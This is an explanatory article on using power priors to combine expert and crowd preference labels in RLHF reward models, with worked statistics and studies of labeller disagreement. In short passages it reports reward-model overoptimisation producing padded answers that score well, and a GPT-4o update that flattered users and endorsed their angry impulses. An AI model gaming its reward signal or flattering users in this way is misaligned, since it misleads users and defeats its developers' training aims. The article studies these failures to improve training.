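# Power priors for combining expert and crowd preference labels in reward models

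## Why combine expert and crowd preference labels?

A power prior is a statistical tool for combining data that an analyst trusts with data the analyst trusts less. The analyst gives the less trusted data a weight between 0 and 1, so a thousand of those observations might count as much as fifty trusted ones. The tool comes from medical statistics, and using it on the data behind AI systems is a proposal assembled from tested parts. The data here are people's judgements about which of two AI answers is better. Some of these people are experts, whose time is scarce and expensive, but most are crowd workers, whose judgements are cheap and vary in quality.

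A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers of language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) collect these labels because much of what the models produce has no answer key. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't check whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people also find it much easier to compare two drafts than to write the ideal one.

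Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference labels to train language models. Lambert (2025) describes it in three steps in a textbook of the same name. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for the response. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. RLHF is now one of several stages in finishing a model, alongside training on tasks with checkable answers. AI judges can also supply preference labels, and academic studies find that they do comparably well, but according to Lambert the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

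### From a comparison to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to comparisons. Write r_A for the score of response A and r_B for the score of response B. The probability that a labeller prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ, of the difference in scores. If the difference is 1, then e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so the labels can only determine differences between scores.

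To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters to reduce the log-loss on each label:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B. The label for B also has a larger effect on the scores, with a slope of 0.73 against 0.27. When 73 of 100 labellers choose A, these effects cancel and the difference stays at 1. But the loss is calculated the same way for mistaken and correct labels, so if careless labelling reduces those 73 votes to 55, the fitted difference drops to 0.2.

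Statisticians describe the same procedure in terms of a likelihood, a prior and a posterior, which are also needed to define a power prior. Suppose ten labellers compare responses A and B, and each independently chooses A with the same unknown probability p. If seven choose A, the likelihood is the probability of those ten choices as a function of p, which is p^7 × (1 − p)^3. It is 0.0022 at p = 0.7 and 0.0010 at p = 0.5, so the choices are a little over twice as probable at the higher value. The prior is a distribution over p that describes how plausible each value is before seeing the labels. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the result to total 1 gives the posterior, which is the updated distribution. With a flat prior, which treats all values of p alike, the posterior has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.13. If 700 of 1,000 labellers had chosen A, the mean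 would be 0.70 and the standard deviation 0.014.

In a reward model, σ(r_A − r_B) replaces p. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the labels, and the total log-loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, so reducing the loss raises the likelihood. The posterior from one batch of labels can serve as the prior for the next, so an analyst could use the crowd labels to form the prior and then update on the expert labels. If every label gets full weight, this gives exactly the same posterior as pooling the two batches. It also keeps the confidence that comes from having many crowd labels, because the formula treats every label as independent evidence about the same p.

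### How a wrong score reaches the trained system

A reward model's errors matter more when developers use it as a training target than when they use it only to predict labels, because training searches for responses that score well, including those that score well by mistake. A reward model that is right on average can therefore still be badly wrong about the responses that training selects. For example, if a language model writes sixteen equally good responses, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring response will have an error of about +1.8 on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an error of that size produces a predicted preference of 85% over an equally good response that was scored accurately, when the true figure is 50%.

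Training also changes what the language model writes, so the reward model soon has to score responses unlike any that the labellers compared. Liu, Shi and Sun give this as a reason why accuracy on held-out labels does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards. Developers usually limit the damage by adding a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Still, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising hard against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower quality as measured by a stronger one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises that work as showing that the learned reward may keep rising while true preference levels off or falls. Known symptoms include padded and repetitive answers that score well but that people dislike.

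### Experts, crowd workers and what they cost

The target preference is the judgement that a reward model ought to learn, and a labeller's reliability is how closely their judgements match it. An expert here is someone whose reliability the developer has good reason to trust on the question being labelled, such as a physician comparing two answers about drug interactions or one of the lab's own researchers applying a policy they helped write. A crowd worker is one of many people the developer recruits online for tasks that require no particular credential.

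Developers choose crowd labellers in different ways. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a philosophical study of the role of labellers, contrasts two early projects. OpenAI's team screened its labellers for agreement. Anthropic's team did not, and chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed with each other on only about 63% of comparisons, according to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

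Hiring experts to train AI has become an industry of its own. Mercor, which hires professionals to grade and correct AI output, advertises an average rate of $86 an hour and says it pays them about $2 million a day. It hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*). Annualised revenue from AI training at Handshake, a competitor, has reached nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million (Hornstein and Weinberg, *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*). Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026 (PYMNTS, 2026, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*). These sums cover many kinds of grading and writing, and preference labels are only part of that work.

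Crowd labels cost far less than expert labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, Prolific workers earned £9 an hour and each label cost about 8 US cents. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports paying £0.41 per example for three crowd labels, and each crowd study finished within two days. It judges that large-scale expert labelling would be costly and hard to arrange because too few experts are available. Both studies used short texts, and comparing two long answers takes longer. Lambert puts a human preference label at about $1 or more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports paying $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, though its annotators were a trained team of fewer than twenty.

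If a lawyer paid $400 an hour takes ten minutes to compare two answers, each label costs about $67, and 2,000 labels cost about $133,000. The same money buys roughly 133,000 to 190,000 ordinary labels at $0.70 to $1 each. The ten minutes is an assumption, and is probably too short for a long contract.

### Experts only, everything pooled, or a discounted crowd

A developer with 2,000 expert labels and 200,000 crowd labels could avoid the crowd's mistakes by training on the expert labels alone, but 2,000 labels are very few for a reward model. In LLaMA 7B, an older and fairly small language model, the layer that produces the score takes in 4,096 numbers per response and needs a coefficient for each. With fewer comparisons than coefficients, many different reward models would fit every label perfectly. Pretraining and penalties on large coefficients reduce this problem, but each subject still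 gets few labels. If the 2,000 labels are spread evenly over fifty subjects, each subject has forty, enough to estimate a preference rate to within about 8 percentage points (one standard error). The crowd's 4,000 labels per subject would reduce that error to less than 1 point.

Good labels can be effective even in relatively small numbers. In the Skywork experiments, Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model on about 290,000 carefully curated pairs from a pool of 16 million, and it beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times larger. But 290,000 pairs is still 145 times what this developer's experts have supplied.

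Pooling all the labels solves the shortage, but the experts then supply only 2,000 of 202,000 labels, just under 1% of the total weight. This does no harm where the crowd agrees with them, and the extra labels make the estimate more precise. But the expert labels have almost no effect where the two groups disagree. Suppose that for one type of comparison, 90% of expert labels favour the more accurate answer but only 40% of crowd labels do, perhaps because the other answer is longer and friendlier. If all the labels were of this type, 40.5% of the pooled labels would favour the accurate answer, and the reward model would learn to score the friendlier one higher.

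Adding more labels does not make up for poor quality. Liu, Zeng and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to their training data, and the resulting reward model did no better than the one they started from. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public preference data and ranked the pairs by how much higher, on average, the models scored the labelled winner than the other response. New reward models trained only on the lowest-ranked fifth did worse than random guessing on a validation set. Because the ten models were trained on the same labels they were used to rank, the low-ranked labels are those that conflict with most of the data. In a pool that is 99% crowd labels, these could include correct expert labels.

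Something similar happened in a commercial product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes taken together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping flattery in check. The case shows plentiful, agreeable feedback diluting a signal that the developer trusted more, but it is not a clean test of pooling labels because the update changed several things at once and combined separate reward signals.

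The remaining option is to keep the crowd labels and count each as a fraction of a label. A power prior does this by raising the crowd's likelihood to a chosen power, the source weight, where a source is any group of labels that the analyst treats as one unit. In the example of the accurate and the friendly answer, the result depends heavily on the weight:

| Weight on each crowd label | Experts' share of total weight | Fitted preference for the accurate answer | Fitted score difference |
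|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (experts only) | 100% | 90% | +2.20 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 65% | +0.62 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 45% | −0.22 |
| 1 (full pooling) | 1% | 40% | −0.38 |

The ranking of the two answers flips at a crowd weight of 0.04. Even a tenfold discount would leave the crowd's preferred answer ahead, because crowd labels outnumber expert labels a hundred to one. Too low a weight loses useful information from the comparisons that the crowd judges well. Discounting also doesn't change which answer the crowd prefers, so at any weight above zero its labels pull the fitted preference below the experts' 90%. And a single weight applies equally to all the crowd's labels, although the same worker may judge tone well and tax law poorly.

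## Do experts and crowds disagree because of error or because of different values?

A developer who gives crowd labels a low weight because they conflict with expert labels is treating the conflict as a sign of error. Crowd workers do make errors, but they may also understand both answers and want something different than the experts do. In that case, reliability is the wrong basis for the weight. Most studies report only how closely the two groups agree, so it takes some work to tell whether a disagreement came from error or from different values.

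### How researchers measure agreement

Two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two labellers each pick the first response half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers gives a kappa of about 0.26.

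Correcting for chance agreement matters when comparing studies with different designs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early project in which people chose the best of four responses. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with their paid labellers 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Chance agreement on a four-way choice is 25%, so the kappas are about 0.47, 0.17 and 0.28. After correction, the 46% is slightly better agreement than Anthropic's 63%. Many projects omit this correction. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate AI systems, criticizes OpenAI's InstructGPT project for reporting raw agreement of 72–77%.

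Kappa can also be misleading. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts who checked the same records agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.07. Nearly all their labels were "correct", so they would have agreed about 92% of the time by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is a related statistic that works for any number of labellers. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so, like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A negative value means the labellers differ systematically. On a rating scale, alpha can treat small differences between ratings as less serious than large ones.

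### How closely crowds follow experts

Anthropic's 63% figure rests on about 320 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which reported it, says the sample was probably poor. Some of the disagreement was plainly error, because the crowd workers often preferred responses with broken web links. But the workers were also applying their own definitions of "helpful", so some of the disagreement may not have been error.

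Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on the crowd's labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did, which suggests that random slips caused some of the disagreement. Training on many labels averages out individual slips, so the model should do somewhat better than the workers if slips were common. The improvement was small, though, so the groups may also differ in a more stable way, or the model may have made errors of its own.

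A more recent reanalysis found a much wider gap. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, went back to SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that 16 older AI systems wrote from 100 articles. Three experts in summarisation research and five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd platform, had scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The reanalysis compared the median score of each group, and also compared each expert with the median of the other two:

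| Criterion | Alpha, crowd against experts | Alpha, one expert against the other two (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Consistency with the article | −0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | 0.57 |

Alpha can be negative even when two raters rank summaries identically, if one scores lower than the other, so the negative figures may not mean that the crowd preferred the summaries the experts disliked. Suppose an expert gives nine summaries a 5 and a tenth a 4, while a crowd worker gives the same nine a 4 and the tenth a 3. Their rankings match, but alpha on an ordered scale is −0.53. Something like this may have happened in SummEval. The experts' median for fluency was 5 on 86% of the summaries, while the crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion. Two AI judges in the same study also had negative alphas with the experts on fluency, although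 their rankings were positively correlated with the experts' rankings. Harsher scoring of this kind would not harm a reward model trained on comparisons.

The disagreement about relevance is harder to explain, because the two groups gave similar scores on average but disagreed about which summaries deserved them. The crowd also barely distinguished the four criteria. The average alpha between pairs of criteria was 0.45 for the crowd and 0.05 for the experts, as though each crowd worker had formed one overall impression and entered it four times. Yet the crowd workers agreed with one another fairly well. SummEval had reported an alpha of 0.49 among the crowd and 0.41 among the experts, which rose to 0.71 only after the experts made a second round of corrections. Agreement among crowd workers is therefore weak evidence that their scores reflect the target preference.

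Low agreement is common in other kinds of labelling. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) took 20 texts from each of 14 papers and found an average alpha of 0.20 between crowd workers and three other human coders. (Language models, which some developers use in place of crowds, reached 0.33.)

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), a study of emotional support, comes closer to separating error from values because people judged both what a reply did and how much they liked it. GPT-5.6 answered Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice, writing one reply in its default style, one as a friend and one as a therapist. Ninety-four American adults rated 90 of these replies, with about three raters per reply, and two clinically trained raters coded 60 of them. The study's checklist of behaviours covered soothing the user, reframing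 the situation, and endorsing the user's own account of what happened and who was in the wrong.

The trained raters agreed well on soothing (a weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses, of 0.80) and on reframing (0.69). Their kappa on endorsement was 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Individual lay raters agreed poorly on all three, and hardly at all on endorsement. Averaging the lay ratings helped, and agreement between the lay and trained averages was 0.53 for soothing, 0.51 for reframing and 0.41 for endorsement. But a majority vote of the lay raters identified only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked.

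Those twelve misses look like errors, because whether a reply takes the user's side depends on the reply's content. The helpfulness ratings are more ambiguous. Lay raters gave the friend's replies 2.87 out of 4 and the therapist's 2.78, although the friend endorsed users' accounts more often. Some raters may have overlooked the endorsement and others may have noticed it and liked it, but a preference label would be the same in either case.

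### How far experts disagree with one another

Experts are a less reliable standard when they disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies on eight factors, using a shared rubric. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum. The correlation is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their scores have little in common. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm.

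They also differed in consistent directions, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, which carelessness alone would not explain. In interviews, one prioritized safety, another keeping the person engaged, and another the person's culture. Averaging their scores would combine three clinical philosophies into a compromise that perhaps none of them would defend. People interviewed afterwards may justify scores they have already given, but the consistent gaps in the scores also support the view that their values differed.

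Experts also disagree with their own earlier judgments. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. When the experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. These shares are all multiples of one eighth, so the number of repeated scores may have been very small. The experts also seem to have applied different standards, since the same language model, before any adaptation, reproduced one expert's exact scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%.

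Disagreement among experts limits how much agreement a developer can reasonably demand of a crowd, but it does not explain the whole gap between experts and crowds. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts rated many separate aspects of empathy, with a median weighted kappa of 0.58. If crowd workers struggled only where the task was hard for everyone, they would agree with the experts most on the aspects where the experts agreed with each other. But across aspects, the correlation between crowd workers' agreement with experts and experts' agreement with each other was only 0.17.

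### What labellers disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two collections of preference labels, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Labellers favoured opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

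| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | Pretending to be a database by describing one or by showing a command prompt |
| Length | 38% | 44% | Advice on a gold or silver necklace in 356 words or 53 |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A comparison of two dishes as a list or under headings |
| Taste | 14% | 22% | Two recipes in nonsense verse |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Schrödinger's cat with more or less physics |
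| Safety | 16% | 0% | Whether to list "acceptable" ways to hit a pet |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Whether to attempt a garbled sum |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | A video game about overthrowing the US government |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Naming the wrong algorithm |

Errors are a minority of the causes of disagreement. The shares are uncertain because they depend on the researchers' reading of small samples. When the researchers labelled 50 new disagreements from each collection, their labels agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6. The shares also describe disagreement among individual labellers, which may have different causes from disagreement between experts and a crowd.

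Different causes of disagreement call for different remedies. A developer can often fix an underspecified task with better instructions. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time when they judged helpfulness and safety together. When they judged the two separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a summarisation project in which researchers gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. The researchers then agreed with the labellers 77% of the time and with one another 73% of the time. Giving the labellers' judgements a low weight would have been a poor substitute for those instructions. Differences over length or taste may remain even when the instructions are clear, and giving one group's labels a low weight then favours the other group's taste.

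A finished reward model does not show whether the disagreement in its training labels came from error or from different values. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on MultiPref's majority labels, its average predicted preference for the response it favoured was 80% on pairs where labellers disagreed and 79% on pairs where they agreed. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 66% and 67%, but the model still did not distinguish between the two kinds of pairs.

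### Labels without a stable preference behind them

Some labels may reflect neither a mistake about the answers nor the labeler's values. The conference paper *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who must answer a question will do so even when they have no opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may also misread the task, or form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

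Their evidence comes from people who rated the same or similar material more than once, on scales up to 100. One person scored an identical exchange of greetings ("Hello", answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?") at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness and an equivalent request 0. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, the same person's scores for near-identical material differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. The researchers classified 44 of the inconsistencies involving exactly repeated material and judged 25 (57%) to be non-attitudes. Because these cases were selected for inconsistency, the 57% is weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are among all labels. Choosing between two responses may also be easier than scoring one on a long scale, and the researchers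 accept that many such choices reflect stable preferences.

Removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings, reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined ratings too lenient. But a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly favor harsh raters. Whether this filtering produces better reward models is still unknown.

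Repeated labels help separate random errors from settled differences of opinion. If all of the 37% disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers came from random errors by the workers, equally likely on every pair, a worker who judged a pair twice would give the same answer only 53% of the time (0.63² + 0.37²). If the workers instead had settled views that differed from the researchers', they would repeat their answers almost every time.

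A labeller can answer consistently and still be wrong. Someone who doesn't know that two drugs interact, for example, will pick the wrong response every time. A developer could test for this by showing labellers the missing fact and asking again, since the fact gives them a reason to switch if they were mistaken but not if they have different priorities.

### What are the labellers there to do?

Knowing why people disagree does not settle whose answer the reward model should learn. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne argues that the choice depends on the labellers' role, and distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority.

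One view is that labellers extend the developer's judgement by applying its standards to more cases than its staff have time to judge. OpenAI's researchers took this view of InstructGPT, writing that they were aligning it "to our preferences". On this view, a labeller who disagrees with the developer is unreliable by definition, and the developer can freely overrule that person or discount their labels.

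When labellers serve as evidence, they tell the developer something it does not already know. If the question is factual, their labels should be weighted by reliability. For example, if physicians are right 90% of the time and crowd workers 60%, and they err independently, one physician's label multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by 9 and one crowd label multiplies them by 1.5, so it takes between five and six crowd labels to match the physician's. Labellers can also be evidence of what a community thinks, like respondents to an opinion poll. In that case, the weights need to correct for who happened to take part, and a labeller who disagrees with the experts is no less informative than one who agrees.

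If labellers have authority, they have a right to decide because they represent the people the system affects. Their labels are then more like votes than measurements, and a low weight gives a labeller less say in how the system behaves. A developer might justify unequal weights by showing that the sample over-represents one group or that a minority needs protection, but not merely by showing that labellers disagree with experts.

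Few existing crowds have much claim to authority in this sense. Coyne says that authority requires a random or representative sample and a developer that has agreed to accept the result. In Anthropic's 2022 project, roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data. Giving their labels full weight instead of discounting them would not have given the public more power or made the process democratic.

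### A drug interaction and a political answer

Discounting the crowd labels can be justified in one comparison but not in another with the same numbers. In the earlier example, 90% of expert labels but only 40% of crowd labels favour response A, and a crowd weight of 0.01 raises the fitted preference for A to 65%.

In a medical version, someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Response A warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and suggests asking a pharmacist about alternatives. Response B is friendlier and calls an occasional tablet harmless. Here the labels are evidence about a fact, so discounting the crowd's labels requires only good reason to think that the crowd judges drug interactions less reliably than the experts, who are pharmacists. Most of the workers who chose B would presumably not want their mistake to count.

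Those grounds apply only to drug interactions. Crowd workers may be better than pharmacists at telling whether a patient would understand the warning. Coyne recommends collecting a separate label for each quality, which would let a developer give the crowd's labels less weight for accuracy and full weight for clarity.

In a political version, a user who is angry about housing costs asks whether rent control is a good idea. Response A sets out the arguments on each side in a detached tone, and response B shares the user's anger and leans towards their view. The experts are the developer's policy staff. They may know more about the effects of rent control, but that does not settle how partisan a chatbot should sound. Coyne would generally leave style to the developer, whose product it is, and political controversies to a representative public, but political tone falls into both categories.

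A developer that treats tone as house style can discount the crowd as a poor guide to its own preferences and take responsibility for the choice. But if it says the public decides, the same weight makes each staff label count as much as a hundred public ones and overturns a 60% majority. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch misattribution and warns that it can appear to shift responsibility onto labellers when the developer has kept control. To give the public a real say, the developer would need to recruit a representative sample for these questions and stop using agreement with its staff to set the sample's weight.

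## What does a power prior do to a source of labels?

A developer with good reason to discount a crowd's labels still needs a rule for combining them with the experts' labels. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, devised power priors for medical researchers in a similar position. One of their examples was a trial of the HIV drug AZT in 183 patients with inherited clotting disorders. An earlier trial had tested AZT on 823 people from a different patient group. With full pooling, the earlier trial's patients would have outnumbered the new trial's by more than four to one.

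Their solution was to raise the likelihood of the earlier data to a power before using it as a prior:

prior(θ) ∝ L(θ | earlier data)^a × π₀(θ)

Here θ stands for the unknown parameters, L is the likelihood, and a is the source weight. The initial prior, π₀, describes what the analyst believed before seeing either dataset. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", because the analyst rescales the result to total 1. Multiplying by the likelihood of the new data gives the posterior:

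posterior(θ) ∝ L(θ | new data) × L(θ | earlier data)^a × π₀(θ)

When a = 0, the earlier likelihood becomes 1 for every value of θ, so the earlier data have no effect. When a = 1, the formula is ordinary Bayesian updating, which gives the same answer as pooling. Ibrahim, Chen and Chu (2012), in *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, keep the weight at or below 1 because it does not generally make sense to weight old data more heavily than new data. That limit applies to each observation, so a large source can still outweigh a small one in total.

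In the AZT analysis, Ibrahim and Chen tried several settings, which gave the earlier trial average weights ranging from 0.02 to 0.53. The estimated benefit of AZT grew with the weight, and its 95% interval excluded zero only at 0.53.

### Expert labels and several crowd pools

For preference labels, the experts take the place of the new trial and the crowd takes the place of the earlier one. It doesn't matter which labels the developer collected first, because the likelihoods can be multiplied in any order. With several crowd pools, each can have its own weight. Ibrahim and Chen proposed this for multiple earlier studies, and Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, give the version with fixed weights. Rewritten for labels, it is

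posterior(θ) ∝ L(θ | experts) × L(θ | pool 1)^(a₁) × … × L(θ | pool K)^(a_K) × π₀(θ)

Here θ stands for the reward model's parameters. Raising a pool's likelihood to a power multiplies each label's log-loss by that power, which acts as the label's weight. For example, a label that would add 1.31 to the log-loss at full weight adds 0.13 at a weight of 0.1. It still favours the same response, but its gradient with respect to θ is a tenth as large.

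The developer decides how to group labels into pools. Ye, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis*, suggest dividing data collected over a long period into several sets, so that each is more uniform. A developer could also divide one crowd's labels by subject, but would then have more weights to choose and fewer labels to base each one on.

### Forty expert labels and 2,000 crowd labels

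Suppose experts prefer the shorter of two answers in 28 of 40 comparisons, and a crowd prefers it in 900 of 2,000. Let p be the probability that the target preference favours the shorter answer. The expert likelihood is p^28 × (1 − p)^12, and the crowd likelihood is p^900 × (1 − p)^1100. A power prior with weight a changes the crowd likelihood to p^(900a) × (1 − p)^(1100a).

A convenient initial prior is a beta distribution, which works like a tally of votes. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) and a mean of α/(α + β). Beta(1, 1) is flat, and it adds one vote to each side of the tally. Multiplying the three pieces together adds their exponents, so the posterior is

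Beta(29 + 900a, 13 + 1100a)

The table shows this posterior at five weights, along with the crowd's own distribution before the expert labels are added (SD is the standard deviation):

| Weight a | Crowd labels × a | Crowd alone: peak | Crowd alone: SD | Posterior mean | Posterior SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none (flat) | 0.289 | 0.690 | 0.070 |
| 0.005 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.138 | 0.644 | 0.066 |
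| 0.02 | 40 | 0.45 | 0.076 | 0.573 | 0.054 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 0.45 | 0.035 | 0.492 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.011 | 0.455 | 0.011 |

At a weight of 0, the mean is slightly below the experts' 70% because the initial prior adds two votes. At a weight of 0.02, the crowd counts as 40 labels, the same as the experts, and the mean is about halfway between the two groups. At a weight of 0.1, the crowd already counts as 200 labels against the experts' 40, and the posterior mean has moved 84% of the way from the experts-only answer to the pooled one.

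The preferred answer changes when each crowd vote has a weight of 0.08. The experts favour the shorter answer by 16 votes, 28 to 12, and the crowd favours the longer one by 200 votes, 1,100 to 900. Multiplying 200 by 0.08 gives 16, so the two margins cancel. The shorter answer's reward score is about 0.80 higher than the longer one's when the developer ignores the crowd, and about 0.18 lower when the developer counts all votes equally.

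Giving each crowd source its own weight can change the result even when the total amount of crowd evidence stays the same. Suppose the 2,000 labels came from two platforms. On the smaller platform, 300 of 500 labels favoured the shorter answer, and on the larger one, 600 of 1,500 did. If workers on the smaller platform had passed a stricter screening test, the developer might give their labels a weight of 0.08 and those from the larger platform 0.02. The two sets would then count as 40 and 30 labels, and the posterior mean would be 0.580. A single weight of 0.035 would also make the crowd data count as 70 labels, but the posterior mean would be 0.540.

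### A wider distribution with the same peak

In the table, lowering the weight widens the crowd's distribution but leaves its peak at 0.45. Raising positive numbers to the same positive power keeps them in the same order, so the value of p with the highest likelihood at full weight also has the highest likelihood at any smaller weight above zero. In a simulation with 200 artificial observations, Ibrahim and Chen similarly found that smaller average weights flattened the distributions of both parameters but hardly moved their peaks.

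This depends on a flat initial prior. If the developer had started with Beta(10, 10), which favours values near one half, the crowd's peak would have moved from 0.450 at full weight to 0.482 at a weight of 0.005, because the initial prior has more influence when a source has less weight.

Ibrahim and Chen also give a formula for the width. It covers generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. A Bradley–Terry reward model belongs to this family if only its final layer is being fitted, because its predictions then depend on a weighted sum of the differences between two responses' features. With a flat initial prior and a large source, the power prior is approximately normal. Its centre is the estimate from that source alone, and its covariance matrix is

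(1/a) × (XᵀVX)⁻¹

Each row of X holds the feature differences for one comparison. V is a diagonal matrix with an entry of p(1 − p) for each comparison, so close calls carry more information about the scores than obvious ones. The weight a enters only through the factor 1/a, which scales every variance equally. At a weight of 0.1, variances are 10 times larger and standard deviations about 3.2 times larger, which matches the increase from 0.011 to 0.035 in the table. At a weight of 0.005, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.157 instead of the correct 0.138, because the approximation is poor when a source counts as only ten labels.

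Shifting the peak requires a model of the workers' errors, a different approach that a later section takes up.

### How many labels is a discounted source worth?

The effective sample size of a source is the number of full-weight, independent labels that carry the same information. For m labels at weight a, it is approximately a × m, because raising a likelihood to the power a scales its information by a, as Reznik (2026) explains in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*. For a beta distribution, Bennett, White and colleagues (2021), in *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*, also count the initial prior by adding its two parameters to a × m, so the crowd's distribution at a weight of 0.02 has an effective sample size of 42 rather than 40.

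Another way to measure effective sample size is by how much a source narrows the posterior. Chen and colleagues did this with two melanoma trials, using an earlier trial of 262 patients to supplement a newer one of 426. At a weight of 0.5, the simple rule counts the earlier trial as 0.5 × 262 = 131 patients. The standard deviation of the estimated treatment effect was 0.047 without the earlier trial and 0.041 with it. Variance shrinks roughly in proportion to sample size, so these figures imply a total of 426 × (0.047/0.041)², or about 560 patients, which is 134 more than the newer trial had. The close match is partly luck, because the standard deviations are rounded and the true figure could be anywhere from about 110 to 160.

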